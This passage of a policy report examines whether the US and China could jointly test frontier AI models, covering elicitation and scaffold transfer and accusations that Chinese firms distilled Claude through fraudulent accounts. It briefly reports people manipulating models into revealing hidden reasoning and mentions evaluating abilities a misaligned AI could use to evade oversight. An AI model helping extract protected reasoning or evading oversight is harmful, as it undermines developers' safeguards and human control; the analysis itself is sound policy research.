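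OpenAI saw some of Claude's step-by-step reasoning and published passages of it, but it got them through the public API, so the joint testing leaked almost nothing extra. The two companies also published their results despite a commercial dispute. Earlier in August, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools, alleging that OpenAI's programmers had broken the terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models.

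In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic nearly went further. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the talks, and Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* summarises the terms. The companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models for vulnerabilities and dangers. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, and would have promised not to retain the other's data.

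*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relays a podcast's account that the companies reached the contract stage but abandoned the deal without signing, for unknown reasons. Ehsan suggests two possible obstacles. A tester who can query a model could use the answers for distillation, and a written warning from a competitor could become evidence in court if the developer released the model anyway. Both are guesses, but the second could lead a company to avoid outside testing even if no secrets leaked, because the tests might find a problem.

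### Why companies can trust each other more easily

The precedent shows that competitors can test each other's public models without obvious damage, but not that they would do the same with unreleased ones. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about threats and vulnerabilities through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that its members do not share unreleased models with each other. A joint US–China test would mean asking these companies to give a Chinese organisation access that they do not give their American competitors.

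Because OpenAI and Anthropic are both American companies, they also have a legal remedy that would be hard to recreate between the United States and China. If one kept data it had promised to delete, the other could sue for breach of contract or theft of trade secrets, and a court could order the offending company to hand over documents and pay damages. An American judgment would be much harder to enforce against an institute in Shanghai, and Anthropic could hardly count on a Chinese court to rule against a state-backed laboratory.

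Trade secrets are a concern even between American developers and evaluators that don't compete with them. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets. If contracts and courts don't fully reassure developers at home, a contract without a dependable court to enforce it will reassure them even less.

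Governments have a partial substitute for courts in the threat to stop cooperating. If each side tests the other's models, each can withdraw access when the other cheats. This would probably deter a tester from publishing a developer's secrets, because the breach would be obvious, but it would do much less to stop the tester from quietly training a model on saved transcripts or copying a useful scaffold. Washington already accuses Chinese firms of distilling American models, and it would be unlikely to accept a promise not to retain data unless it could check compliance.

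### Sharing knowledge but not the model

A third group wants American and Chinese experts to discuss testing but does not want either side to open its models to the other. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, proposes regular meetings between government technical experts. They would exchange testing protocols, red-teaming techniques and ways of reducing risk, without either side having to make concessions in return. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that Chinese institutions might find the latest American models useful for cyber defence. But they would keep access to those models off the agenda, and they agree with the analyst Paul Triolo that such access is now "politically radioactive" in the United States.

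Knight and Singer propose stricter limits on what countries share. The two sides would discuss how to set up red teams, how to use other AI models as attackers in place of human experts, and how to run laboratory studies, with harmless substitutes, that measure whether AI helps people synthesise dangerous compounds. Each country would keep secret its specific tactics, its dangerous biological knowledge and the details of what its testers found. The two sides could discuss safeguards outside the model, such as content filters, but not anything that requires access to its inner workings.

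Others would share more. *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (Wong, 2026) proposes a joint committee to maintain benchmarks for dangerous autonomy and power-seeking. Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, also wants safe channels for scientists to report "red flags" in particular models, especially closed ones. Xiao suggests a joint technical working group to discuss evaluation methods and what testing to expect before a model's release.

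Suppose Chinese testers discover that a long conversation about vaccine research gets one of their own models to give dangerous advice about pathogens. Under Knight and Singer's rules, they could tell the Americans that long conversations are worth testing, and through Wong's channel they could report that their model had failed. But either way, they would not have tried the conversation on an unreleased American model, so if it had the same flaw, the Americans would still have to find it themselves.

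Current policy is closest to this third position, since Bessent has spoken of exchanging testing practices but not of giving the other side access to models. Even exchanging testing practices is more technical than RAND would like.

The supporters of joint testing, its opponents and those who would share only knowledge disagree on several points:

- Whether a safer rival is good for one's own country. Supporters of joint testing and of sharing knowledge think it usually is, while RAND worries about what China would do with more reliable AI.
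- How much a few weeks' early sight of a model is worth. Opponents expect the value to rise as AI progress speeds up. Supporters answer that most of what a tester sees will soon be public anyway, which is true of open-weight models and much less true of models that stay closed.
- Whether experts can describe good testing without giving away the tactics that make it work. The case for sharing only knowledge depends on this. If the useful part is in the details, general advice will be safe to share but won't improve anyone's tests very much.
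- How many dangerous flaws a rival's testers would find that nobody else would. The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic suggests some, but neither company was testing an unreleased model.
- Whether a tester would honour a promise to delete what it had seen, when the developer could neither check nor sue.

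## Whether elicitation methods would help a rival

Two teams can test the same model on the same tasks and get very different scores, because the scores depend partly on how well each team draws out the model's abilities. A rival who took part in a test might learn better methods for doing this and use them on its own models, which is why Bucknall and colleagues call the sharing of elicitation techniques particularly sensitive. The benefit would depend on whether the methods were still secret and whether they worked on a different model.

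### Why a score depends on the tester

If a model solves a task in 10% of attempts, the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so the model will succeed at least once about 65% of the time. Two testers could therefore correctly report 10% and 65% for the same model. The higher figure matters more when an attacker can keep trying and can easily recognise a success, such as a program breaking into a server.

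This calculation only works if attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success. A model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine also averages 10%, but extra attempts will not raise its score.

Besides changing the number of attempts, testers can prompt the model to check its work. They can add a scaffold (many researchers call it a "harness") that lets the model hand part of the job to another copy of itself. They can also give it a larger token budget, so it has longer to explore and correct mistakes, or fine-tune it to use an unfamiliar tool.

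Researchers already knew in 2023 that such methods could substitute for a lot of training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed published results and converted each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain". A gain of 5 means that the method improves performance as much as training with five times the computing power would. Most of the methods had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20.

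Davidson and colleagues give the example of Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that could use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained with about 20 times as much compute. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Many of the gains also applied only to a narrow set of tasks, whereas more training tends to help with almost everything.

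### What larger budgets and better scaffolds add

The most careful recent measurements of token budgets come from AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks, all with the same simple scaffold. They set token limits higher than usual and let the models submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, they told the model whether each answer was correct.

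| Benchmark | Usual budget → tested budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget (points) | Gain from resubmitting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (work at a command line) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
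| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two kinds of gain overlap, so they can't be added together. The gains also varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it.

Cyber tests are especially sensitive to the token budget. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models are at least 80% reliable on cyber tasks that would take a skilled person up to roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, that rises to roughly 14 hours.

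These effects are large, but a rival would not need to learn a secret to get them. On the simulated network attacks, AISI found that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, "requiring no specific technical sophistication from the operator". In the earlier cyber tests, a run limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. A Chinese developer can read this in AISI's publications and raise its own token budgets.

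Scaffolds take more skill to build, and the evidence on how much they matter is mixed. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on five models. The first was a simple loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. The second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a full plan before starting. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffold, while GPT-5.5's differed by only 6.

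The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software defect. If those runs are counted as failures, the gap is 14 points. The simple loop also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, so Starace could not fully separate the effect of the design from that of the tools.

METR (2026) found no advantage in two scaffolds that developers had optimised for their own models. It compared Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with its own general-purpose scaffolds on long software tasks, using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. When it resampled the results many times to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in 14.5%.

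A scaffold can also save money without raising the score much. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that the same model's pass rates differed by at most 8 points across scaffolds, while the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Using fewer tokens could help a rival short of chips more than a few extra points would.

### Which methods work on another model

Many elicitation methods are already public, and a rival gains nothing from seeing those. AISI published a protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design outside tests. Bucknall and colleagues' example of a sensitive technique is telling a model to "think step by step". Anyone can do this, and some reasoning models now have it in their standing instructions.

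Private methods that work on only one model are not much use to a rival either, unless the rival still has access to that model after the test and can use them to get more out of it. Only private methods that also improve other models would give the rival lasting help.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how well a leading developer's private methods transfer. But researchers have developed many scaffolds on one model and tested them unchanged on another. In most of these experiments, an AI model built the scaffold by reading records of failed attempts, editing the tools or instructions, and trying again.

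In one of the most relevant tests, *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a team led from Fudan and Peking universities started with a bare scaffold and improved it with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 over ten rounds and about 32 hours. GPT-5.4's score on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. When the team attached the finished scaffold to other companies' models, DeepSeek-V4-flash rose from 51.7% to 61.8%, Alibaba's Qwen-3.6-plus from 56.2% to 62.5%, and a small Gemini model from 36.5% to 41.6%.

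A scaffold tuned on an American model did help Chinese ones. But Lin and colleagues had tuned it on the same 89 tasks they used to test the transfer, so part of the benefit may have come from knowledge of those tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs not used in the tuning, the new scaffold raised GPT-5.4's success rate only from 75.2% to 75.6%, although the model used 12% fewer tokens.

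Other experiments mostly found gains of a few points. *HarnessCompass* (2026) tuned a scaffold on GPT-5.4 and moved it to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which improved from 70.2% to 73.6% on tasks not used in the tuning. *SelfSearch* (2026) moved scaffolds in both directions between American and Chinese models. Two scaffolds developed with GPT-5.6 Sol raised DeepSeek V4 Flash from 81.7% to 83.3% and 85.0%, and two developed with DeepSeek V4 Pro raised GPT-5.6 Luna from 75.0% to 79.2% and 76.7%.

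A Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5, had the largest gains. With a scaffold that *Harness^2* (2026) had refined for Gemini 3.5 Flash, it improved by 17.3 points on coding tasks, while Claude Opus 4.8 improved by 2.6. In *MemoHarness* (2026), a scaffold developed with GPT-5.3-Codex raised the scores of all six other models by an average of 9.8 points, and GLM-5's by 23.3. Opponents of joint testing could fairly cite these results, because if weaker models have the most room to improve, the side that is behind gains the most from a borrowed scaffold.

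Some scaffolds hardly transfer to another model. *AutoSaddler* (2026) moved scaffolds from Claude Opus 4.6 to the smaller Haiku 4.5. The scaffold from the paper's own method added 5.6 points, but those from two other automatic methods added only 1.4 and 0.2. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) warn in *VERSE* that a tuned scaffold can also gain little on new tasks, because some of its improvement may come from fitting the tasks used to tune it.

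The parts of a scaffold also differ in value. When Lin and colleagues added each part of their scaffold separately to the bare version, the stored lessons raised GPT-5.4's score by 5.6 points, the tools by 3.3, and the code that supervises the model's steps by 2.2. The new system prompt lowered the score by 2.3. If this holds more generally, a tester who copied the system prompt might be copying the least useful part.

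Elicitation methods would help a rival even less if the developer trained the model and its scaffold together. In *CoTrace* (2026), a substantial part of the gain from such training depended on keeping the two together. One of the trained models solved 24.7% of a set of software repair tasks with an outside scaffold and 35.0% with the one it was trained with. There is also no single best scaffold for a rival to steal. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared three scaffolds on seven models and found that the best one varied by model. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) tested 66 combinations of model and scaffold and found that a developer's own scaffold was not consistently the best for its model.

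Most of the transfer experiments also overstate what a rival would gain from a borrowed scaffold, because they compare it with a basic one, and a leading Chinese developer already has something better. In Lin and colleagues' test, the tuned scaffold beat the bare version by 7.3 points but Codex by only 5.1. Developing a good scaffold independently can also be very cheap. *SelfSearch* spent $4.03 on the search that produced one of its scaffolds, which tied with Codex, the best of nine scaffolds in a public comparison on DeepSeek V4 Flash.

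For ordinary software work, then, a leaked scaffold would probably save a capable rival some engineering time and not much else. The evidence is weaker for specialised subjects such as cyberattacks, because none of these transfer experiments covered them and the best methods may well be secret.

It is also unclear how quickly a leaked method would lose its value. Lin and colleagues think stronger models need less help because they can work out for themselves much of what the scaffold supplies. But in Starace's experiment, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from the elaborate scaffolds on the harder tasks.

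### Who learns from whom during a test

Developers sometimes teach testers their methods, because testers who don't know the best ones may underestimate the model. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically, though there may have been none to share. METR did the work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published report.

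An American developer would find it much harder to give a Chinese tester the same assurance. Sharing its best elicitation methods would give the tester knowledge that might transfer to other models, but without those methods the tester could declare a model safe after seeing only some of its capabilities.

Testers sometimes get better results without the developer's own scaffold, though. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete software tasks that take a person 2 hours and 42 minutes about half the time. With OpenAI's Codex scaffold, the estimate was under an hour, although METR could not use exactly the same tasks for both. In a case like this, the developer has more to learn from the tester than the reverse.

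A developer could learn testers' elicitation methods by reading its own logs. When testers use their scaffold with a model on the developer's servers, each request normally contains the instructions, descriptions of the tools and the results of earlier steps. METR's Triframe scaffold, for example, asks one copy of the model for strategic advice, several others to propose the next action, and several more to rate the proposals. A developer could work out that design from the pattern of requests, although METR has already described it publicly.

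The logs would reveal only part of Lin and colleagues' scaffold. A developer hosting the model could read the scaffold's 12 stored lessons, which were its most valuable part, because the model has to receive them as text. But the 1,364-line program that carries out the model's commands could stay on the tester's computers, so the developer would see what the program returned and would have to guess at its code.

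American testers avoid this exposure when they run released Chinese open-weight models on their own machines. They have already tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on AISI's 32-step network attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, according to NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to. To test the next Kimi before its release, they would probably have to use Moonshot's servers, and Moonshot could then study how they got their results.

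How much Moonshot would learn is uncertain. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI noted that the scores it measures on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets. CAISI may have deliberately chosen simple, uniform conditions, but the lower scores give no reason to think that its methods for coding tasks are better than the developers'. Its methods for testing cyberattack or weapons capabilities could be better, since it can draw on government expertise that no Chinese company has.

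The subject of the test therefore affects how much either side gives away. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) lists safer subjects for unofficial US–China talks, including the technical details of evaluations for abilities that could help a misaligned AI system evade oversight. Methods for getting the best performance out of a model in a simulated attack on a power grid would be much more sensitive.

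### An experiment that would settle the question

The most direct test would apply one leading lab's private elicitation methods to another lab's model. American developers could try this among themselves before anyone involved China. The first lab would give a neutral evaluator a fixed version of its methods, including its prompts, tools, scaffold and rules for choosing between attempts. The evaluator would then run the second lab's model on unseen tasks with those methods, with the second lab's own best methods and with good public ones. All three runs would need the same token budget and number of attempts, because otherwise a gain from a bigger budget could be mistaken for a gain from better methods.

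The second lab's gain from the borrowed kit is the score with that kit minus the score with its own. The score with the public kit would show how much of either score anyone could have achieved without private methods.

The evaluator would need many tasks, because the differences between kits are likely to be small. For a model that solves about half of its tasks, the standard error of the score is roughly the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / *n*, where *n* is the number of tasks. That is 5.3 percentage points with 89 tasks and 2.2 with 500. Running every kit on the same tasks would make the comparison more precise.

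The second lab should then get a few weeks to improve its own kit using only public methods. If it caught up, a leak would have saved it a few weeks of engineering. If it could not catch up, and the borrowed kit also improved its next model, developers would have good reason to keep their elicitation methods from a rival's testers.

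## The accusations that Chinese developers distilled American models

A rival could also use the transcripts of a test as training material. American developers take this danger seriously because they believe that Chinese companies already collect answers from their released models and train on them. Developers in both countries use this technique, called distillation, often to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. But American developers accuse Chinese companies of distilling their models without permission, on a huge scale, and through fake accounts.

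### The first suspicions

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. Within days, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had improperly taken data through OpenAI's API. Wildeford recalls in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, discussed the matter on television that month.

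OpenAI complained to the House Select Committee on China in a memo on 12 February 2026. It told the committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, according to Just Security. OpenAI also reported that Chinese actors were trying to recreate the whole process of training a model, not just copy its answers.

### Anthropic's disclosure of February 2026

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three companies of distilling Claude. It said that together they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with the model. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these and Moonshot for over 3.4 million. DeepSeek, which had faced such accusations the longest, accounted for over 150,000, or less than 1% of the total.

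The companies sought different capabilities. MiniMax concentrated on coding and on the use and coordination of tools. Moonshot also sought data analysis, computer vision and the ability to operate a computer, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade other answers against a set of criteria. Such grades can serve as the reward signal in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also had Claude rewrite politically sensitive questions in forms that would pass Chinese censorship.

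Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

Anthropic said it had identified all three companies with high confidence from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and technical traces of the systems that sent them. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was running and checked the timing against the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

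Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. Anthropic published no logs, account records or internet addresses, and the one prompt it printed only approximated the real ones. Security companies often withhold such evidence so that attackers don't learn how they were detected. But Anthropic also did not show how many of the exchanges were used as training data or how much they improved any model.

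Anthropic also had a political interest in the answer. It supports American controls on chip exports and argued that rapid Chinese progress did not show that the controls were failing, because much of that progress depended on American models. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had itself agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over its use of their books. The settlement makes Anthropic an awkward complainant, but it has no bearing on whether the accusation is true.

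### How industry and government responded

By early April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, describes gaps in this cooperation. As of June, xAI did not belong to the forum. Cloud companies such as Amazon also sell access to other developers' models, and Amazon promises customers that it will not show their prompts or the answers to those developers. A distiller can therefore spread requests across several hosts so that each sees only part of the pattern. Companies are also unsure how much they may share under antitrust law and the Stored Communications Act, which limits disclosure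 of customers' data. CNAS suggests that they exchange hashes, digital fingerprints that would let two companies discover that they had received the same suspicious prompt without disclosing its contents to each other.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 22 April. The bill would direct the government to identify and punish foreign companies that extract abilities from American models. A day later, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused China in a memo of running distillation campaigns through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. ASIS International quotes the memo.

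Export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in June. CNAS says that even putting a company on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist might not stop American hosts from answering its prompts, because the department had not treated API access as a controlled item. The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did control API access, but only to those two models and for less than three weeks. CNAS wants the president to use emergency powers to bar American companies from providing AI services to designated foreign companies.

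The accusations continued on 10 June, when Anthropic wrote to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren alleging that Alibaba, whose AI laboratory makes the Qwen models, had extracted responses from Claude. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* puts the alleged extraction at more than 28.8 million exchanges across almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

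On 22 July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, as Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. The administration said Moonshot had used the results in its new model, Kimi K3. Stan's *White House* (2026) reports that an official also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

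Fable 5 is unlikely to have shaped most of Kimi K3. Because of the June export order, Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to the public for only about three and a half weeks by 22 July. If Moonshot trained K3 on Fable 5's answers, it probably did so near the end of K3's training.

### The September claims

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development and said DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million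 was misleading because it left out the cost of acquiring the distilled data.

Some details in the advisory are hard to accept as written. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek updated R1 and V3 after their first release, but that doesn't explain the discrepancy in dates. The list for Moonshot even includes an open-weight model, GPT-oss-20b. These errors don't disprove the main accusation, but they are a reason to want the underlying evidence.

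Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also from September, is more specific. It covers seven Chinese developers and gives much larger counts than the February disclosure.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude disclosed in February | Exchanges with Claude disclosed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
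| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai | none | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| SenseTime | none | no figure |

Some of the exchanges may not have been used for training. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had quietly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and shown the customers Claude's answers. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but Anthropic does not say what proportion. Z.ai used Claude partly to tidy up reasoning it had already collected.

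The forwarding may also embarrass the developers at home. Anthropic says one of the forwarded requests came from a user with probable links to the Chinese military, who thought they were using Kimi to analyse surveillance footage.

Developers can obtain Claude's answers without prompting it themselves. Anthropic warned that resellers often save their customers' conversations without permission and sell them to AI companies. SenseTime's training material included conversations bought from such vendors. MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company. The reseller offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from China, and Anthropic infers that its purpose is to collect conversations.

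Anthropic's report does not clearly support the White House's account of Kimi K3. Its section on Moonshot mentions Claude Opus but not Fable 5. The report describes only one attempt to distil Fable 5, by Z.ai, which gave up because of the model's cyber safeguards. Anthropic may know more than it published, or the government may have had other sources.

OpenAI followed on 30 September with *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It had caught people manipulating its models into revealing their hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the activity grew from a low level on 1 July to 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when OpenAI shut it down. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" to people working for Moonshot but gave no technical evidence, and it was unsure whether all the activity was connected. It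 has since fixed the flaw and told the Frontier Model Forum that other developers' models have the same flaw.

### What China and the companies say

China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the three agencies the next day. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The spokesperson promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry had said in July that many American companies distil Chinese models. Chen and Li, who write for the state-run Global Times, added that the agencies had provided no evidence.

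The complaint about evidence is fair, at least on the public record. But the agencies and Anthropic both accept distillation as a legitimate technique, so defending it does not answer their accusations. They object to false identities, stolen payment cards and evasion of regional restrictions, which the ministry's reported reply did not address. The comparison with American companies is also weaker than it looks, because many Chinese models are open-weight and can be used without a fake account.

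Chinese officials were more flexible in private. In July, US Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu. According to a US official cited in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), the Chinese side defended distillation but said it was open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft. It made no concrete commitments.

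The accused companies have said little. Moonshot did not answer Reuters or CyberScoop when they asked about Kimi K3 in July. On its website, the company wrote that K3 performed at the frontier level in its own tests but trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

### How much of China's progress distillation explains

A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks said Washington believes distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

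CNAS makes the most detailed public case that distillation matters, based partly on the volume of data. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure contained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for R1's supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate good solutions. CNAS concludes that even one company's share of the exchanges would far exceed R1's dataset.

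But CNAS divides the total equally among three companies that took very unequal shares. If all the exchanges were about the same length, DeepSeek's 150,000 contained only 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, fewer than R1's dataset contained. MiniMax's contained well over 100 billion. The September figures make the argument stronger for DeepSeek too, though some of its 12.1 million exchanges were customers' requests that it may never have used for training.

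CNAS also argues that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for companies in such a competitive market to put this much effort into distillation if it were not worthwhile. The effort is good evidence that the companies find distillation useful, but it doesn't show that distillation is their main source of progress. The same problem applies when the agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of Chinese development. Companies may distill simply because buying answers is cheaper than producing equally good data themselves.

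Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. In April 2025, for example, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts". These sources show that distillation is common and that some Chinese researchers worry about depending on it, but not how much worse the best Chinese models would be without it.

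Benchmark scores can't settle this either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on software engineering than on abstract puzzles, as one would expect if they had been trained on American models' answers. CNAS admits that the same pattern would appear if Chinese developers had put their limited resources into the most profitable skills.

Distillation very probably helped Chinese developers, especially with coding and tool use, which the campaigns targeted most. The published evidence does not establish that it explains most of China's progress.

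Better evidence would have to establish both who did what and how much the distilled answers helped. On the first question, American developers could show their account records to an auditor acceptable to both sides, and Chinese developers could show the same auditor where their training data came from. To measure the benefit, someone would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled answers. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the Chinese developers' starting models nor their data, and that the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at full scale. Smaller versions are affordable, but their results might not hold for the largest models. Anthropic could start by publishing the details of its own research, which it says found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

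### What the dispute has done to safety contacts

The September summit went ahead despite the dispute, two weeks after the agencies' advisory, and the two presidents confirmed the planned official dialogue on AI safety. In July, Paul Triolo had told Reuters that American sanctions and Chinese retaliation could "scuttle" both the summit and the dialogue, depending on how many companies Washington targeted. BNN Bloomberg's *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* (2026) reported that Beijing was considering whether to restrict foreign access to Chinese models.

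Joint testing is harder to agree on because it requires cooperation from the companies in the dispute. Moonshot and DeepSeek make some of the open-weight models that American testers have most reason to examine before release, but the US government has accused both of theft and threatened Moonshot with sanctions. Anthropic and OpenAI, in turn, would have to give a Chinese organisation the kind of access they have spent the year trying to shut down.

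Defences against distillation could also spoil a test. Anthropic looks for large volumes of repetitive prompts about a few valuable skills, and a thorough red-teaming exercise produces much the same pattern. The three agencies advise developers to "subtly alter" their models' answers when they suspect distillation. If a developer did this to a tester, by mistake or on purpose, the tester might underestimate the model without knowing it. The developer would have to exempt Chinese testers from these defences, and the testers would have to trust that it had done so.

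How much such an exemption would give away depends on the model. Chinese developers can already collect or buy conversations with Claude models on general sale, so testing one of those would add little. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it never offered to the general public, so testers would gain access to models that distillers have not reached. Testers might also see answers that paying customers cannot get, because developers often switch off cyber safeguards for them, like those that made Z.ai give up on Fable 5.

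## Whether test transcripts are enough to train a rival model

Anthropic has alleged distillation campaigns that ran for weeks or months through thousands of accounts. A test before release may last only a few days, so a rival who kept the transcripts would have much less material to train on. How much the smaller amount matters depends first on how the rival uses the transcripts.

### Imitating answers, imitating reasoning and grading

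The simplest use of another model's output is to imitate its answers. The rival collects prompts and the answers that a stronger model (the teacher) gave to them, then trains its own model (the student) to produce the same text. Suppose *x* is the prompt and the teacher's answer consists of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. In the standard formula, which *LARK* (2026) sets out, training adjusts the student's parameters θ to reduce the loss

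L(θ) = −(1/*n*) Σₜ log *p*_θ(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *p*_θ is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the teacher's preceding tokens. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training therefore changes the student most where the teacher wrote something the student was unlikely to write. This training requires only text, so a rival could use saved transcripts long after its access to the teacher ended.

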